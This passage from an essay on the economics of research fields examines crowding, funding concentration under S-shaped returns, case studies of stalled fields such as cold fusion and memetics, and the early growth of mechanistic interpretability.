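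Other teams later redid many of the rushed structures and eventually recovered most of the lost quality. The lasting cost is the money spent redoing the work, which Hill and Stein estimated at between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, assuming about $120,000 per structure. A newcomer to a crowded topic can therefore reduce a field's results in two ways, by repeating other people's work and by making them hurry.

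Losing a race does less harm than many scientists fear. Hill and Stein (2023) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that teams beaten to a structure were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although the winners got more attention. If scientists knew this, they would have less reason to rush, but also less reason to avoid a crowded topic.

### Evidence from large fields

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They expected that when too many papers come out at once, readers rely on the famous ones, and new ideas compete so much for attention that none spreads. The ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers had a correlation of 0.25 with the next year's ranking when the field published 1,000 papers a year, and 0.74 when it published 100,000.

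They also measured how often new papers disrupted earlier work, meaning that later authors cited the new paper without citing the work it was based on. The last column below shows their percentages multiplied by the number of papers.

| Papers per year | Share that disrupt more than they develop | Share in the top 5% for disruption | Number in the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
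| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

The number of highly disruptive papers keeps rising, but with steeply diminishing returns, since a hundred times as many papers yield only about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. This estimate may be too pessimistic. If researchers in big fields cite more earlier work out of habit, their fields will look less disruptive whatever the papers contain.

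Chu and Evans said they couldn't rule out other causes. In their supplementary material, they suggested that small, new fields may try many directions until they find a fruitful one, which then lets the field grow. In that case, the stable list of leading papers would be a sign of success. Field size still had an effect after they allowed for the passage of time. But a young field with a hundred papers a year is smaller than the fields in even the first row of the table.

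Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues' *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (2015) has better evidence on how the right strategy changes as a field matures. According to Nautilus' *Why is biomedical research so conservative*, they analysed more than 2 million papers and almost 300,000 patents on over 30,000 molecules. They built a network in which each discovery links two molecules, then simulated how many experiments different strategies would need to find a given share of the known links.

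Biomedical scientists mostly studied well-known molecules and others close to them. This was an efficient way to start exploring the network but a poor one later, when riskier choices would have found more. James Evans, who worked on both this study and the one with Chu, told Inside Science that he would have expected scientists to take more risks as the returns to safe experiments diminished, but they took fewer. In the simulations, publishing failures would also have helped, because scientists could then have avoided repeating failed experiments.

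Researchers in a small field may therefore be right to all study the same few objects. This habit becomes wasteful once the field is large, and by then it may be hard to break.

### Do AI tools make it worse?

AI tools could increase crowding if they work best where there is already plenty of data. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, of which about 311,000 used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and got almost five times as many citations. But as a group, the AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than the others. Papers that cited the same AI study were 22% less likely to cite one another.

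The second figure is more worrying. Papers that share a source but don't cite each other are usually further apart in subject than papers that cite each other. However, the closest non-citing pairs are much closer than the closest citing pairs, as one would expect if some teams were unknowingly doing nearly the same work. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated where data were abundant, much as machine learning researchers concentrate on a few datasets.

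The loss of breadth is small, and the study can't show that AI caused it. Most of its evidence also predates today's language models. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI were more novel and more cited on average, though this depended on how researchers used it. The two findings are compatible because papers can differ from past work and still resemble one another.

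### When duplication is worth paying for

In the example with 20 approaches, one person is enough to find out whether an approach works. Suppose instead that every approach works, but each attempt has an even chance of showing it. Twenty people choosing at random would then find 7.9 working approaches on average, and 60 would find 15.6. Tripling the field nearly doubles its results because many repeat attempts succeed where another failed.

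Parallel attempts can be worthwhile even when one success is enough. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, costs $5 million and would produce $100 million of benefits, a funder should pay for seven. The seventh still adds about 5 percentage points to the chance of success, which is worth slightly more than it costs. Running them one at a time would take about four attempts on average, since the funder could stop after a success, but it might take seven times as long. The attempts must be independent for this argument to hold, because seven teams that share a mistaken assumption are little better than one.

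Independence matters just as much in checking results. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, compared 51,292 published claims about how drugs affect genes with the results of a large automated experiment. Claims from a single paper matched the experiment 19% more often than chance. The best-supported claims, which averaged about seven papers each, matched it 45.5% more often than chance.

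Some of this difference existed before anyone repeated the work. The first papers on claims that later won strong support matched the experiment 72% of the time, compared with about 60% for claims that stayed in one paper. Well-supported claims were also about 45% more likely to replicate if they came from many separate teams than if a few authors dominated. Without that independence, claims backed by many papers were about as reliable as those that appeared in only one.

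Fast communication can reduce this independence. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, ran 16 data-science competitions, controlling who could see whose solutions. Groups with less efficient networks consistently found better solutions. This complicates Donoho's case for sharing everything immediately, because people who can all see the best method so far may drop the alternatives too soon. The competitions were much shorter than the life of a research field, so they don't show how much isolation would be best for one.

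### Growing fast is different from being large

All these problems depend on how many people are in a field. Fast growth causes another problem, because the people who can train newcomers have to take time away from their own research to do it.

In this invented field, 100 experienced researchers would each produce one result a year if no newcomers took up their time. A newcomer produces 0.2 results in the first year and takes up 0.3 of an experienced researcher's time. After a year, the newcomer is experienced too.

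| Newcomers this year | Results this year | Results per person | Results next year if nobody else joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 10 | 99 | 0.90 | 110 |
| 50 | 95 | 0.63 | 150 |
| 100 | 90 | 0.45 | 200 |

A field that has had 200 members for years produces 200 results, while one that has just doubled to 200 produces 90. If the field keeps doubling every year, its results double too, but they never rise above 0.45 per person. Mentoring also limits how fast the field can grow, because with more than about 330 newcomers, the mentors would run out of time and some newcomers would have to teach themselves. A course like the phage group's raises this limit, because one teacher can train many people at once.

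Peer review has the same difficulty, since newcomers write papers before they are ready to review them. If everyone in the example submits one paper a year, each paper needs three reviews and only experienced researchers can review, each of them normally writes three reviews a year, but six in a year when the field doubles. Large machine learning conferences are especially vulnerable because they depend on volunteers to review thousands of papers within a few weeks. Tired reviewers may rely more on famous names and familiar methods, which would make the crowding worse.

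When results per researcher fall in a fast-growing field, the cause could be duplicated work or the burden of training newcomers. If results recover within a year or two of recruitment slowing down, the cause was probably training, and the field could have grown more slowly or hired more teachers. If they stay low, duplication is more likely, and publishing failed experiments or paying people to try approaches nobody has chosen would help more.

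## Concentrating or spreading money when returns are convex

Duplicated work is a reason to divide money among several research agendas (lines of research with their own methods and aims). If the agendas are identical and returns diminish from the start, an even split is best. If returns increase at first, an even split can leave every agenda with too little money to get past its slow start.

### How many agendas to fund

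The table applies the Hill curve, with *n* = 3 and *K* = 100 researcher-years, to several identical agendas that nobody has started. Results are in multiples of one agenda's full value.

| Researcher-years to divide | One agenda | Two agendas | Three agendas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| 300 | 0.96 | 1.54 | 1.50 |

If 150 researcher-years were split evenly between two agendas, each would get 75, just short of the inflection point at 79. Marginal returns are still rising in both, so moving effort from one to the other gains more than it loses. With 300 researcher-years, the second 150 would add only 0.19 to an agenda that already had 150, but 0.77 to a new one.

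A good rule of thumb is to fund as many agendas as possible while giving each close to 126 researcher-years, the point where average returns peak. On this curve, one agenda is best for budgets up to about 182 researcher-years, two for budgets from there to about 311, and three for budgets from there to about 438.

Firms with several factories face a similar choice. The economist Thayer Watkins points out that a firm that can choose its number of plants will generally have constant returns, even if a single plant doesn't. A foundation with a hundred identical agendas to choose from could likewise keep buying two thirds of an agenda's value for every 126 researcher-years. The S-shape therefore matters most to funders who can afford only one or two agendas. (Real agendas differ, so a large funder who starts with the best ones will still have diminishing returns.)

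When the agendas differ, the best division still leaves at most one funded agenda on the convex part of its curve. If there were two, the funder could move a researcher-year to the one with the higher marginal return. That would raise the recipient's marginal return and lower the other's, so moving another researcher-year would gain even more.

Udell and Boyd (2014), in *Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids*, simulated an auction of 36 goods in which the chance of winning each one followed an S-curve as the bid rose. In the best division of the bidder's budget, nearly every good got either nothing or enough to reach the concave part of its curve.

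They also proved that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method can be relied on to solve large cases quickly. Srivastava and Bullo (2014), in *Knapsack problems with sigmoid utilities*, reached the same conclusion for dividing a fixed budget. A donor with five agendas can still try every combination. For large problems, Udell and Boyd approximate the answer by replacing the slow start of each curve with a straight line from the origin to the point where average returns peak, then solving the easier problem. With a single budget limit, the loss from this approximation is no more than the largest gap between any one curve and its line. For the example curve, that is about 15% of one agenda's value, however many agendas there are.

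### Why the best next dollar can mislead

When all returns diminish, a funder can give each dollar to whichever agenda would gain the most from it. With an S-curve, this method may never fund the better agenda.

Suppose one agenda produces results of 0.03√*x* from *x* researcher-years, so its returns diminish from the start, while a second agenda follows the example curve. The first researcher-year spent on the second agenda would add only a millionth of that agenda's value. A funder who looks only one researcher-year ahead would therefore put all 150 into the first agenda, for a total of 0.37. Putting all 150 into the second would produce 0.77. The best division would put 138 into the second and 12 into the first, for a total of 0.83.

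Some effective altruists suggest comparing projects at the scale where each has a good chance of success. The funder multiplies the value of success by its probability, then divides by the cost. A $2 million project with a 30% chance of producing 100 units of benefit has an expected benefit of 15 units per million dollars. A $10 million project with a 60% chance of producing 400 units has an expected benefit of 24 units per million. A donor with $10 million should choose the larger project, but a donor with $5 million should choose the smaller one unless others will help pay for the larger.

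This approach leads to large bets, and a small change in an estimate can greatly change how much funding an agenda should get. On the example curve, the average return never exceeds 0.53 percentage points per researcher-year. If the money could earn a steady 0.54 points elsewhere, the agenda should get nothing, but if it could earn only 0.52, the agenda should get more than 126 researcher-years. Further research to improve the estimate is very valuable when a project is this close to the threshold.

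### Gambling and donor lotteries

Increasing returns can also make it sensible to take risks with money. A donor who can pay for 63 researcher-years would get 20% of an agenda's value, while twice as many would yield 67%. If nobody else will contribute and the donor has no better use for the money, any double-or-nothing bet with more than a 30% chance of winning is worth taking. Betting on red at a European roulette wheel, which wins 18 times in 37, would raise the expected share of the agenda's value from 20% to 32%. But a donor who can pay for 126 researcher-years gains nothing from the roulette bet, even if the winnings could fund a second, identical agenda.

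A donor lottery, in which a random winner directs everyone's money, is a better gamble than one at a casino, which takes a share. Suppose a hundred people put in $1,000 each, and the winner could find a charity that does 50% more good per dollar by spending $5,000 worth of time on research. The $100,000 pot would then do as much good as $150,000 of ordinary giving, or $145,000 after subtracting the winner's time. Each ticket has a 1% chance of winning, so its expected value is $1,450 in ordinary giving.

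The donors don't need to agree about which causes matter, since each donor's chance of winning is proportional to their contribution. The gain depends on the winner doing the research and finding something good that can use $100,000.

A lottery can also give one donor enough money to get an agenda past the stage where returns are low. Ten researcher-years on their own add only 0.1% of an agenda's value, but a 10-in-126 chance of directing 126 researcher-years adds 5.3% on average. Donors who can agree on an agenda could get the same expected result without gambling by pooling their money.

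### When the donor is unsure

All these calculations assume that the donor knows the curve. The next table shows the expected total result of dividing 150 researcher-years among identical-looking agendas when the donor's beliefs about each agenda's *K* are lognormal with a median of 100.

| Standard deviation of *K* (natural log scale) | One agenda | Two agendas | Three agendas |
|---|---|---|---|
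| 0 (*K* is known) | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 1.11 |

With enough uncertainty about *K*, spreading the money does better than concentrating it. An agenda with a *K* of only 20 would yield 94% of its value for 50 researcher-years, and a donor who funds three agendas has more chances of finding one like that. The case for concentration is therefore much weaker than it looks from the first table, unless there is good evidence about how much work each agenda needs. The case for spreading depends on how good the donor's reasons are for thinking that some agendas need little work.

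Doubt about whether an agenda can work at all, by contrast, need not change whether it is better to concentrate or spread the money. If each agenda has a 50% chance of being hopeless, and the values of successful agendas add up, the expected value of every way of dividing the money halves and their ranking stays the same.

The ranking can change if the agendas are different routes to one goal, so that a second success adds nothing. Here the curve represents the chance that a workable agenda will have succeeded by a given point. If whether one agenda is hopeless doesn't depend on whether the others are, spending 300 researcher-years on one agenda gives a 48% chance of reaching the goal, splitting them between two gives 62%, and splitting them among three gives 58%. If all the agendas depend on the same doubtful assumption, splitting the researcher-years between two gives 47%, slightly less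 than funding one.

Staged funding is often better than choosing at the start. Suppose exactly one of three agendas can work, nobody knows which, and the funder again has 300 researcher-years. Funding one agenda gives an expected result of 0.32, splitting the total evenly between two gives 0.51, and splitting it among all three gives 0.50. If spending 50 researcher-years on each is enough to show which one works, the funder can stop the other two and put the remaining 150 into it, for a result of 0.89.

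The advantage disappears if each agenda needs 100 researcher-years before anyone can tell whether it will succeed, because the money has run out by then. A funder may also stop too soon. After 50 researcher-years, the successful agenda has produced only 11% of its value, so a funder who expects more than that would close all three. It may be better to judge an agenda by whether its researchers have built what they need for the next stage. Researchers may also decline to join an agenda if they expect the funder to leave.

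### Several funders at once

When returns diminish, funders can do fairly well by looking for the best opportunity and moving on when it is full. Increasing returns give them a reason to coordinate. Ten funders who can each pay for 15 researcher-years, and who choose among ten identical agendas, would get these results:

| How they choose | Expected total result |
|---|---|
| Each funds a different agenda | 0.03 |
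| Each picks at random | 0.14 |
| All fund the same agenda | 0.77 |

Larger funders can make the opposite mistake. If each of the ten could pay for 126 researcher-years, they would produce about 6.7 by funding ten agendas but only about 1.0 by all choosing the same one. They need to know how much the others are giving and to which agendas.

Funders who can't discuss their plans might all pick an agenda that stands out, such as the one with the best-known leader. Their combined money may get the agenda past its slow start, but it can also bring back the herding that harms crowded fields. A Kickstarter-style pledge coordinates funders more precisely, and it is easier to enforce than a pledge to change careers because a third party can hold the money.

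### Evidence on grant size

Research councils face a similar question when they choose between a few large grants and many small ones. In *Big Science vs. Little Science*, Fortin and Currie (2013) studied 374 Canadian researchers in animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution. They compared each researcher's grants from the country's main science council over four years with the researcher's number of papers, citations, citations to the most cited paper, and number of highly cited papers.

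They estimated the percentage by which results rose for each 1% increase in funding. A figure above 1 would favour large grants. In ecology and evolution the figure for papers was 0.39, so doubling the grant was associated with about 31% more papers. Only one of the twelve main estimates was above 1 (1.14, for citations in chemistry), and it wasn't significantly different from 1. Seven were significantly below 1.

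Dividing the money also produced better top results. On average, the most-cited paper from one researcher with twice the average grant had 14% fewer citations than the most-cited paper from a pair of researchers with average grants. Below about C$16,000–25,000 a year, results may not have changed with funding, but Fortin and Currie had too little data to be confident of this threshold.

*Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues, 2016) covered 12,720 researchers in Quebec, using grants from 1998 to 2012 and papers from 2000 to 2013. Its equivalent figures were between 0.08 and 0.32, but they depend heavily on a few unusual researchers. With outliers removed, most estimates rose but stayed below 1. The estimate for highly cited papers in natural sciences and engineering reached 1.22, which implies increasing returns.

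Mongeon and colleagues found that the 20 best-funded researchers in natural sciences and engineering received about 40 times as much money as their colleagues but published only about five times as much. Many were deans or heads of department, so their grants may have paid for work that appeared under other people's names. The study didn't claim to have found the cause.

Percentages can also make constant returns look like diminishing ones. A researcher might publish five papers without a grant and one more for every $20,000 of funding. Doubling the grant from $20,000 to $40,000 would then raise output from six papers to seven, an increase of only 17%, although each dollar adds the same amount. Mongeon and colleagues' smoothed curves avoid this problem because they plot results directly against funding. Most rose quickly and then flattened, often at around C$50,000 a year, and the curves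 for natural sciences and engineering turned down at around C$300,000. This is better evidence of diminishing returns, though the curves still compare different researchers.

Counting papers and citations may miss the new ideas that large grants are supposed to encourage. Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023), in *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, counted "emerging keywords" in the output of 182,810 Japanese grants in life science and medicine. These keywords were the 5% of indexing terms whose use was growing fastest in a given year. Researchers with larger grants generally produced more of them, but projects that received less than 5 million yen produced the most per yen.

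Their method favours small grants in two ways. It credits a grant with everything the lead researcher published in the next six years, including work that would have happened anyway. It also leaves out papers by other project members, who are more numerous on large grants. Ohniwa and colleagues acknowledge the second problem.

*Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 papers on the subject, 24 of which compared funding size with performance. Most of those 24 found that returns levelled off or diminished above some size, which varied by field and country. About half of the 92 papers covered medical science, and more than half dealt with the United States or Canada.

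*Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* (2016) reports that earlier studies suggest a critical mass of about five to eight members for a research group, but offer no conclusive evidence of economies of scale. This roughly agrees with Kenna and Berche's advice to support medium-sized groups.

### From laboratories to agendas

These studies, like the British data on research groups, mostly come from established fields, where someone else has paid much of the fixed cost. They are therefore weak evidence about what the first small grant to a new agenda would achieve. Their measures also suit new agendas poorly, because a team still building its instrument may publish almost nothing and produce no fashionable keywords.

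Large shared equipment is also mostly missing from the evidence. Mongeon and colleagues left out infrastructure grants. Fortin and Currie found that researchers who had received them did no better, but recorded only whether someone had such a grant, not its size. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) notes that science often advances by building things like telescopes, particle accelerators and databases. Small grants can't pay for a telescope unless the recipients pool them.

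The studies also compare grants made to individuals and groups, whereas a funder of new fields has to choose between agendas. Aagaard and colleagues excluded papers on how funders divide money among subdisciplines. A funder could put 150 researcher-years into a single agenda by funding fifty people for three years each. That would spread the money among researchers, so the evidence for small grants doesn't count against concentrating it on one agenda. If the agenda needs an expensive instrument, the funder could pay for one that all fifty can use.

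## Young fields that stalled or dissolved

A funder who has put 50 researcher-years into an agenda and seen few results has to decide whether it needs more people or is a bad idea. Past fields that stalled are hard to learn from, because a small field may have failed for lack of people or lost its people because nothing worked. Cold fusion, memetics, molecular nanotechnology and neural networks all spent years on the margins of science, and more people would plausibly have helped only some of them.

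### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989, the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion on a tabletop. They had passed a current between palladium and platinum electrodes in heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and reported more heat than they thought chemistry could explain. Laboratories around the world tried to reproduce the result, and most failed. In November a panel for the US Department of Energy advised against any special funding, though it favoured modest support for carefully designed experiments.

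Cold fusion had many researchers. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008), in *The dynamics of scientific discovery*, counted 1,637 authors and 871 publications between 1980 and 2005, more than their search found for bird flu. Yet the cold fusion network never joined up, although quantum computing's had done so with 171 authors. Its densification exponent was 0.99 ± 0.02, so it didn't get denser as it grew, unlike the seven other networks.

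Bettencourt and Kaiser blamed the failure on a lack of shared concepts and techniques, but the exponent may reflect the failure itself. If thirty teams each publish one negative result and leave, they add thirty separate clusters to the network, whatever the reason for their results. The exponent is also a poor early warning, because quantum computing's network didn't get denser before 1994–95 either. Rapid growth isn't a reliable sign of success either. Ackermann's *Failed information epidemics* (2006) describes how an exciting claim can set off a rush of papers that dies out when nobody confirms it.

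Cold fusion lacked an experiment that worked reliably in other people's laboratories. In *Gatekeeping*, Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026) argue that most attempts in 1989 weren't true replications, because Fleischmann and Pons hadn't published enough detail for others to copy their experiment. By one account, the pair found excess heat in only 10–20% of their palladium electrodes, while a famous failed attempt at MIT tested one. If that account is right, even an exact copy of the experiment with one electrode would find nothing at least 80% of the time, and a team would need between 14 and 29 electrodes for a 95% chance of seeing the effect at least once.

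This makes the early failures weaker evidence against cold fusion, but it also shows why adding people didn't help. The energy department's panel pointed out that anyone could dismiss a failed experiment by saying it hadn't worked for unknown reasons. Negative results therefore didn't settle the question, and the next team couldn't learn from them what to change.

Cold fusion's reputation collapsed within months, which reduced both the number of people working on it and the quality of their work. The physicist David Goodstein wrote in 1994 that cold fusion papers almost never appeared in refereed journals, and that researchers in the field rarely criticised one another because they felt under siege. Some also kept their best results secret, hoping to make money from them.

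Funding has returned on a small scale. From 2015 Google paid for about 12 projects involving some 30 researchers, who reported in 2019 that they had found no evidence of the effect. The European Union then gave nearly €10 million to two projects. ARPA-E, the US energy department's agency for high-risk research, followed with about $10 million for eight more. ARPA-E justified its funding with a kind of critical-mass argument, that funders wouldn't give the field enough money to produce convincing evidence until it already had such evidence. The agency planned to look for one repeatable experiment first, and to support broader research only if it found one.

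Messinger and colleagues think the early rejection very probably discarded some interesting science. They note that a third of the reviewers in a second government review, in 2004, found the evidence for nuclear reactions at least somewhat convincing. They argue that when a discovery could provide cheap, clean energy, scientists should demand strong evidence before dismissing it. Two of the three work on a project that ARPA-E funds, and they call their history partial.

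Their argument about the stakes is a good reason for a small, staged investment like ARPA-E's, since $10 million is little to pay for even a slight chance of a new energy source. But it doesn't show that a larger field would have succeeded. Hundreds of people worked on cold fusion when interest was highest, and 37 years later its supporters are still looking for an experiment that would convince everyone else. The field is small mostly because it failed, although its size may since have made recovery harder.

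### Memetics

In 1976 the biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" for a piece of culture, such as a tune or an idea, that spreads by imitation much as a gene spreads by reproduction. Memetics was the attempt to build a science on this comparison. It attracted much public attention, but Whiten (2001), in *Plenty of profile but a dearth of results*, was already sceptical of its achievements.

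Memetics never had much of an institutional base. It had an online journal, the *Journal of Memetics*, which started in 1997, and a discussion group that met regularly from 1998 to 2001. According to *Why Did Memetics Fail?* (Chvaja, 2020), the journal published only 41 original studies before it closed in 2005 for lack of good submissions.

Edmonds (2002), one of the journal's editors, had warned in *Three Challenges for the Survival of Memetics* that academics would look elsewhere if memetics remained just a way of thinking about culture and produced no usable results. New Savanna's *Memetics is Dead but What's the Study of Cultural Evolution Otherwise About?* (2015) recounts that, in the journal's last issue, he blamed the comparison between genes and memes for the field's failure to produce such results.

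Chvaja compared memetics with a more successful rival, gene-culture coevolution, which studies how culture and genes shape each other. For example, people whose ancestors kept cattle are more likely to carry a gene that lets adults digest milk. This field also began in the 1970s with a handful of people, who started with mathematical models of when it helps to learn from others and didn't insist on dividing culture into gene-like units. Later researchers tested the models' predictions. In one experiment, people copied whoever was most successful, and when everyone had done equally well, they copied the most common choice.

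Memeticists argued about what a meme was. Some said it was information stored in the brain, one said it was a tendency of certain neurons to fire, and others counted pots, songs and written words as memes. No available experiment could decide between these definitions. The students of leading memeticists rarely carried on their work, whereas a third generation of researchers is now working on gene-culture coevolution.

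Both fields started small, so size is unlikely to explain the difference. Chvaja chose the two fields knowing how they had turned out, and accepts that other factors, including errors in the theory, may have contributed. But it is hard to see how more money would have helped memetics, since additional researchers would probably have produced more definitions.

Researchers kept studying the questions memetics had raised after the field itself died out. In 2019 the psychologist Susan Blackmore, one of the last prominent memeticists, wondered whether memetics was the same as conventional cultural evolution theory, in which case she "might as well give up on memetics".

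### Molecular nanotechnology

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "assemblers", tiny machines that would build almost anything by precisely bonding atoms together. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) found that a few advocates had promoted this idea ever since without attracting much money or scientific interest.

A much larger field meanwhile grew up under the same name. Most of what scientists now call nanotechnology is chemistry and materials science at very small scales. The US government launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and a 2003 law authorised about $3.7 billion over four years for such research. The initiative largely left Drexler out. Bettencourt and Kaiser found 521,075 publications on nanotechnology between 1990 and 2010. Anyone who judged Drexler's programme by the popularity of its name would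 therefore have thought it was thriving.

Muehlhauser suspected that the advocates had made their own position worse by courting the public before they had done much technical work, and by being dismissive of chemists, the people they most needed to recruit. He saw the same pattern in cryonics, the practice of freezing people who have died in the hope that future medicine can revive them. According to one cryonicist, scientists who study the effects of cold on living tissue changed their society's rules to keep cryonicists out and threatened to boycott the only company that sold suitable storage vessels. Muehlhauser was very unsure whether any of this mattered, since both fields may have stayed small simply because people doubted that their main ideas would work.

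Whether molecular assemblers could work is still in doubt. In 2001 the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that a machine's fingers would be too big to place individual atoms, and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his designs didn't need such fingers. In 2006 the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems would be able to do, and recommended funding experiments that could test the theory.

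A small experimental programme would have cost very little compared with the whole initiative, and might have shown whether the idea deserved more funding. Drexler's proposal also has an obvious threshold, because an almost finished assembler can't build anything. Molecular nanotechnology may therefore have failed because the field was too small, or it may have been impossible however large the field grew, and we can't tell which from its history.

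### Neural networks

A neural network is a set of simple connected units that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of its connections. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced an early version, the perceptron, in the late 1950s with money from the US Navy. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving that simple perceptrons couldn't do certain basic tasks.

The best-known example is "exclusive or", where the output should be on if exactly one of two inputs is on. A single unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold *t*. The unit must switch on for either input alone, so both weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ must be greater than *t*. It must stay off when neither input is on, so *t* can't be negative. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ is also greater than *t*, so the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are on.

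Adding a middle layer of units solves the problem, but researchers had no widely known way to train that layer. Many of them and their American funders turned to programs that followed explicit rules. Those who stayed were scattered across psychology, engineering and physics, so it is hard to say how many there were or what they spent.

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which works backwards from a neural network's error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. Interest in neural networks revived, then faded in the 1990s as other methods did better on many tasks. It returned after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012 and has lasted since.

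The first revival of neural networks might have come sooner if more people had worked on them. Paul Werbos's 1974 thesis described how to apply backpropagation to neural networks, but few researchers noticed. A larger or better-connected field would have been more likely to spread the idea before 1986.

No number of researchers could have built AlexNet in the 1970s. Training it took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. The Cray-1, a leading supercomputer of 1976, could do at most about 160 million a second, so it would have needed about a century, even with enough memory. The computing power and data AlexNet needed eventually came from outside the field. Video game players paid for the development of graphics chips, and people who posted photographs online supplied the data.

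Neural networks needed people to keep studying them until computers were good enough. That suggests that in the 1970s, steady support for a small group would have been a better use of money than a crash programme.

### What money for field-building achieved

Muehlhauser also studied donors who tried to build up young fields. He concluded that the obvious methods, such as paying for conferences, fellowships, professorships and research centres, often work.

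| Field | Money from foundations | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Bioethics | $10–20 million, late 1960s to 1970s | 84% of US medical schools required an ethics course by 1984, compared with none of the 94 that answered a survey in 1972 |
| Law and economics | At least $4.45 million, 1985–89 | Eight more leading law schools started programmes or centres |
| Geriatrics | $451 million by 2012 | More training and research, and questions about older patients in medical licensing exams |

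Bioethics had money, but it also benefited because the American Medical Association had left ethical questions to individual doctors. As a result, when courts and government commissions needed experts, they turned to the new bioethicists. In Europe, medical societies kept control of the subject and bioethicists had much less influence.

Early returns in law and economics were very high. Douglas Baird, who later became dean of the University of Chicago Law School, recalled getting tenure for pointing out that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. He and his colleagues could use methods that economists had already developed. Their field therefore had easy advances to make near the start, as the neglectedness rule assumes, but a field that has to invent its own methods may not.

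Donors can also waste money in a movement that later succeeds. In the 1970s, American conservatives spent millions on public-interest law firms organised by region. The firms relied on local businesses, which tended to drop free-market principles when a government policy benefited them. A report in 1980 persuaded several foundations to change their approach, and later firms that specialised in particular issues won far more important cases. The first firms failed because of how their backers had organised them, which more money wouldn't have fixed.

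Muehlhauser studied most of his cases quickly. He chose them partly because they resembled early research on the risks of advanced AI, and partly because good sources existed. Success in the fields that grew mostly required persuading or training people, and none depended on a new machine that might turn out to be impossible. These cases show that money can create jobs, courses and influence, but they are weak evidence that money could have rescued cold fusion.

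### Was small size the cause?

The table compares the four stalled fields with four possible explanations.

| Field | Too few people? | No shared method that worked? | Lost its reputation? | Absorbed by another field? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold fusion | Not at first | Yes | Yes, within months | No |
| Memetics | Probably not | Yes | Gradually | Partly, as a rival took over its questions |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Possibly | Yes | Yes, among many chemists | No, but a larger field took its name and most of the money |
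| Neural networks | In part | Yes, for networks with several layers | Yes, but it recovered | No |

All four fields lacked a shared method that worked, but so do many young fields that later succeed. It is more informative to ask whether a larger field would have found one. Neural networks best support a critical-mass account, because a bigger community would probably have adopted backpropagation sooner, though more researchers could not have made up for the lack of computing power.

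Memetics is the clearest case where more resources would have been wasted, since memeticists didn't find testable questions while researchers in a rival field of similar size did. More money for cold fusion in 1989 would probably have been wasted too, unless it had paid for laboratories to exchange materials and test many electrodes in the same way, which would have required cooperation more than it required more researchers.

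### Fields that left no record

These cases can't show how often young fields fail, or how often small size is the reason. Bettencourt and Kaiser wrote that most new research directions lead nowhere. They also thought it was probably impossible to identify a new field's first papers without knowing what happened later.

Suppose people try to start 1,000 fields and 50 succeed. Historians write about all 50 successes but only 19 of the 950 failures, or 2%. Anyone who relied on their books would conclude that 50 of 69 new fields succeed, or 72%, when the true figure is 5%. If historians wrote about 10% of the failures instead, the apparent success rate would fall to 34%.

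The failures that people remember are also unusual. Cold fusion became famous because its proponents promised unlimited energy at a press conference, and memetics because Dawkins wrote a bestseller. A field that died because it only ever had three members would have left hardly any trace. Failures caused by small size are therefore the most likely to be missing, so the well-known cases may understate the importance of critical mass.

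Funders could fill some of this gap from their own records. They know which new lines of research they funded and later dropped, how many people worked on each one, and what those people said they still needed when the funding ended.

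## The growth of mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the parts and computations inside it. For example, a researcher might ask which internal steps led a language model to an answer, then alter one of them and see whether the answer changes. The field took its present form in about 2020 and has grown quickly since. Its researchers have also released many free tools, so it is one of the likelier parts of AI safety research to have had increasing returns, if any has.

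### From a few articles to hundreds of researchers

People were looking inside neural networks long before the field had a name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice back to the 1980s. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus found that the early layers of AlexNet detected edges, while deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. Between 2016 and 2019, many language researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict one fact, such as the length of a sentence, from a model's internal activity. Image researchers and language researchers often asked similar questions without treating them as one subject.

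In 2020 Chris Olah and his colleagues began publishing the "Circuits" articles, which argued that image-recognition networks are made of understandable features connected by understandable algorithms. Others extended the idea to language models. By 2023 researchers had identified the parts of a model that continue a repeated pattern and worked out how a small network does a simple kind of arithmetic. By mid-2024 they were extracting features from models with billions of parameters.

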